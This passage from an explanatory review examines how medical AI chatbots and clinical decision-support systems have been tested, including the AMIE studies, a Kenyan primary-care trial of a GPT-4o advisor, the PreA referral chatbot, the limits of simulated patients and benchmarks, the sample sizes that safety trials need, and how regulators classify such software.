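Simulated users also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, they chose the right action either all ten times or never, whereas real people given the same combination made different choices. A simulation like this can't show that a system works for most users but fails a minority.

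The simulator was a simple model that was given the whole scenario and instructed to ask for help. Simulated patients with personas and rules about what to disclose might behave more like real people. Their developers could check by repeating the comparison, with real people and simulated patients using the same system on the same cases.

Scores on exam questions were no better at predicting how well people would do when using a model. The researchers picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' results. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions about a scenario, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

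### Newer systems that lead the interview

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were already old when the study appeared. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. More medical knowledge alone would not have helped much in this experiment, since the models recognised nearly every scenario when given the facts.

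A system that leads the conversation might do more. Google's *SymptomAI* (2026) tests this idea with people describing their own symptoms, though it is not a repeat of the Oxford study. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five AI agents. Agents that first conducted a full symptom interview produced more accurate differential diagnoses than an agent that let the user direct the conversation, as most chatbots do.

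Clinicians in the study also made their own diagnoses from the text of the conversations. The agents' odds of being right were 2.56 times the clinicians' odds. This shows that the agents were good at interpreting a conversation, but the clinicians could not ask any questions. The accuracy figures also depend on the 1,228 participants, about 9% of the total, who later reported a diagnosis from a clinician. People who saw a doctor and came back to report the result probably differ from those who didn't. The comparison also stops at the agent's list of diagnoses, the point at which most of the Oxford participants went wrong.

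In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied what users gained from the conversation. Their agent, also from Google, helps people prepare for an appointment by asking about their symptoms and drawing up questions for the doctor. Of the 802 participants, 460 answered a survey afterwards. Preparedness was 73.8% among participants who used the agent and 62.0% in the control group. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations without knowing which group they came from also preferred the agent's, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants' own. A score based only on doctors' judgments may therefore be a poor measure of how much a conversation helped the patient.

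### AMIE with patient actors

Google's AMIE is one of the few systems that researchers have tested in a clinic as well as in simulation. Tu and colleagues first compared it with 20 primary care doctors in an OSCE-style study. Patient actors played 159 scenarios from Canada, Britain and India, and each actor consulted both AMIE and a doctor by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 qualities, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

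To find the source of the advantage, Tu and colleagues had AMIE make diagnoses from the doctors' conversations as well as its own. It was about equally accurate with both, and more accurate than the doctors. AMIE was therefore better than the doctors at interpreting information, but no better at obtaining it. In MedRoundsQA, by contrast, models lost much of their accuracy when they had to ask for the facts themselves. AMIE's developers had trained it specifically for medical interviews, which may explain part of the difference.

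Typing probably put the doctors at a disadvantage, as in Microsoft's test, and they had only two practice sessions. AMIE's replies were much longer, which may have made it seem more attentive. Only about 13 of the scenarios involved a patient with no new disease, although much of a primary care doctor's work is ruling disease out. In separate tests with simulated patients, AMIE was less accurate when the patient had limited English.

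### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The next study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested a newer version of AMIE with real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. The researchers released the results in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed version in October, according to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

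One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history, suggested possible diagnoses and, if the patient asked, described next steps to discuss with the doctor. The treating doctor then received the transcript and a summary. Another doctor watched the patient's screen throughout each chat and could stop it if there was a risk that someone would come to harm, if the chat caused distress, if AMIE gave potentially harmful advice, or if the patient asked to stop.

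The supervisors never stopped a chat. They made remarks to the patient three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct a date. Two of the three remarks concerned emergencies, where an unsupervised mistake could do the most damage. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors made corrections or additions in up to six chats.

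By the 3/n rule, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3% after 100 chats without one. That limit applies only to patients like those in the study, and clinic staff had already screened out anyone who seemed to need emergency care, so the study provides no evidence on whether AMIE would recognise an emergency in a real patient. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, and anyone who had no computer or whose main language was not English. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits, but about half of the participants were under 50.

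Two people had to leave the study after starting a chat because they wanted to talk about something other than the complaint in the clinic's records. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health problem. Simulated patients hardly ever depart from the recorded complaint, because the case record that defines them also states why they came.

### How accurate were the diagnoses?

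Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis. Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's records and decided on the most reasonable final diagnosis. Two doctors then compared this diagnosis with AMIE's list.

| Position of the final diagnosis on AMIE's list | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 of 98 | 56% |
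| In the first three | 73 of 98 | 75% |
| In the first seven | 88 of 98 | 90% |

These figures would be high for a short text chat without an examination, but the final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE, because the treating doctors had received its transcript, including the list of possible diagnoses. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the reference was usually the doctor's own opinion. If AMIE's list influenced that opinion, agreement between the two is weaker evidence that AMIE was right. The 46 cases with a confirming test are better evidence, and AMIE's accuracy in them was still high but tended to be lower than in the others.

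A panel of doctors also rated the diagnoses and treatment plans from AMIE and the treating doctors, without being told the source of each. The ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or for the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but the panel rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The study had only 98 patients, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that AMIE's plans were as safe as the doctors'. The blinding was also imperfect, since evaluators offered a guess about the source in 84% of cases and about 70% of those guesses were right.

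The comparison was also unequal because the treating doctors could examine the patient, read the medical records and consult AMIE's summary, while AMIE could do none of these. AMIE tended to produce longer lists of diagnoses, which the researchers cut to match the length of the doctors' lists. Having less information probably led AMIE to consider more diseases and therefore propose more tests, so its weaker scores for cost may not come from poor judgment.

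### What actors had not shown

Real patients gave AMIE mostly favourable ratings, but lower ones than actors had given it in earlier studies. The gap was clearest for trust. Fewer than half of the patients felt that the system would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy. Actors don't share private medical information of their own, so their ratings of trust mean little. Doctors who read the transcripts also rated AMIE's empathy and handling of concerns higher than the patients did.

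The treating doctors returned surveys for 60 cases, but in 16 of these they had not had a chance to read the transcript. Among the other 44, they called the preparation helpful in 75% of cases and somewhat harmful in one case. In interviews, they compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said that patients arrived better organised.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients fared better or worse than they would have without AMIE. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them behave differently from someone using a chatbot alone. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial meant to address part of this problem by comparing Google's system with standard practice among patients of Included Health, an American healthcare provider.

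### A trial that counted treatment failures

The strongest evidence about patients' health comes from a trial in Kenya of a system that advises clinicians and never talks to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which took place at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most consultations there are with clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the system, and enrolled 9,691 patients. For officers who had the system, GPT-4o read their notes during each consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

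The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers telephoned the patients, and doctors who didn't know which group each patient was in judged the reported events.

| | With the system | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
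| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the system, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the system and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If failure was more common at some clinics than at others, the raw rates would be misleading. In either analysis, the difference could be due to chance. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

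The system had a much clearer effect on the notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of the notes higher when officers had the system's help. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher in each category. Officers could copy the system's suggestions into the record, so some of this improvement may be in the writing rather than the care.

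Officers often did not fully follow warnings, which may explain part of the gap between notes and outcomes. A panel reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8%. Officers followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The generalist doctors in the NOHARM study also left out many of the AI's good suggestions. However, 4.2% of the advice the panel reviewed was unsafe to some degree, so officers who followed every alert would have made some new mistakes.

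### How large a safety trial has to be

Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the system had harmed anyone, but they state that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group to detect a change in a rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% probability:

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

In the control group, 17 of 4,654 patients died or went into hospital, a rate of 0.365%. If a system reduced this rate by a quarter, to 0.274%, a trial would need about 60,000 patients per group to detect the difference, by the formula. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the Kenyan researchers planned to enrol 50% more patients. The same increase here would bring the total for both groups to about 180,000, nearly 20 times the size of their trial. Their simulations also suggested that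 detecting modest differences in rare events would require more than 100,000 patients.

Researchers could instead recruit people at high risk, who have serious events more often, or record close calls such as delayed referrals. Testing a system on a benchmark with hundreds of separate emergencies can also show that it is dangerous before any patient uses it, which would be a good reason not to start the trial. Passing the benchmark would still be weak evidence about patient outcomes.

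### A trial that measured time and satisfaction

The chatbot PreA is closer to the diagnostic dialogues in the benchmarks, because it interviews patients directly. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of PreA at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. PreA interviews the patient for about three and a half minutes, then writes a referral report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Of the 2,069 patients in the analysis, a third used it alone, a third used it with help from staff, and a third didn't use it.

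Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the PreA chatbot without help from staff and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it. Patients who had used it also rated ease of communication with the specialist higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44. Help from staff made no significant difference, which suggests that most patients could manage the chatbot by themselves.

Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the control group's reports, which contained only the patient's age and sex. The difference mainly shows that specialists find a report with some information more useful than one with almost none.

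The trial did not measure whether patients recovered sooner or whether specialists missed fewer diseases. A shorter consultation could mean that the specialist already had the history, or that an important question was never asked. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' notes in 66.7% of the cases reviewed and rarely contradicted them, but many notes contained no diagnosis to compare.

### When the model changes

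Clinical trials take longer than the time between model releases. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients between April and July 2025 and published its results in June 2026, when GPT-4o was two years old. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for that moment, not a fixed estimate of what such systems can do.

The system being tested can change even during a short study. Halfway through the Boston study, AMIE's replies became too slow, so the researchers replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but the 90% figure for diagnosis is an average over two versions. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing PreA before enrolling anyone.

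Simulated patients are well suited to comparing versions of a model, because a developer can run the same cases before and after a change. Before their trial, Tao and colleagues used 300 simulated patients to compare PreA with a version trained further on recordings of local consultations. The further-trained version did worse. It copied the doctors' habits, including an unfriendly tone, and offered no diagnosis in 30% of cases that needed one. The team used the original version in the trial. A drop in a benchmark score after an update is a good reason to hold the update back, although an unchanged score doesn't guarantee that patients will do as well as before.

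### What regulators ask for

The United States, the European Union and Britain classify software as a medical device largely according to what its maker intends it to do. A company that sells a chatbot for diagnosing patients has to support that use with evidence. A general assistant may fall outside the rules if its maker tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis, even if many people do.

EU and British rules require the maker of a medical device to carry out a clinical evaluation, which assesses clinical data on the device's safety and performance for its intended purpose. The data can sometimes come from studies of an equivalent device, so a new trial isn't always necessary. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration clears many moderate-risk devices once the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and it requests clinical data for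 only some of them. American law also exempts certain software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that it had no authority over the system in Agweyu and colleagues' trial. Ethics committees approved the study, and an independent safety board reviewed the results as they came in and could recommend stopping the trial.
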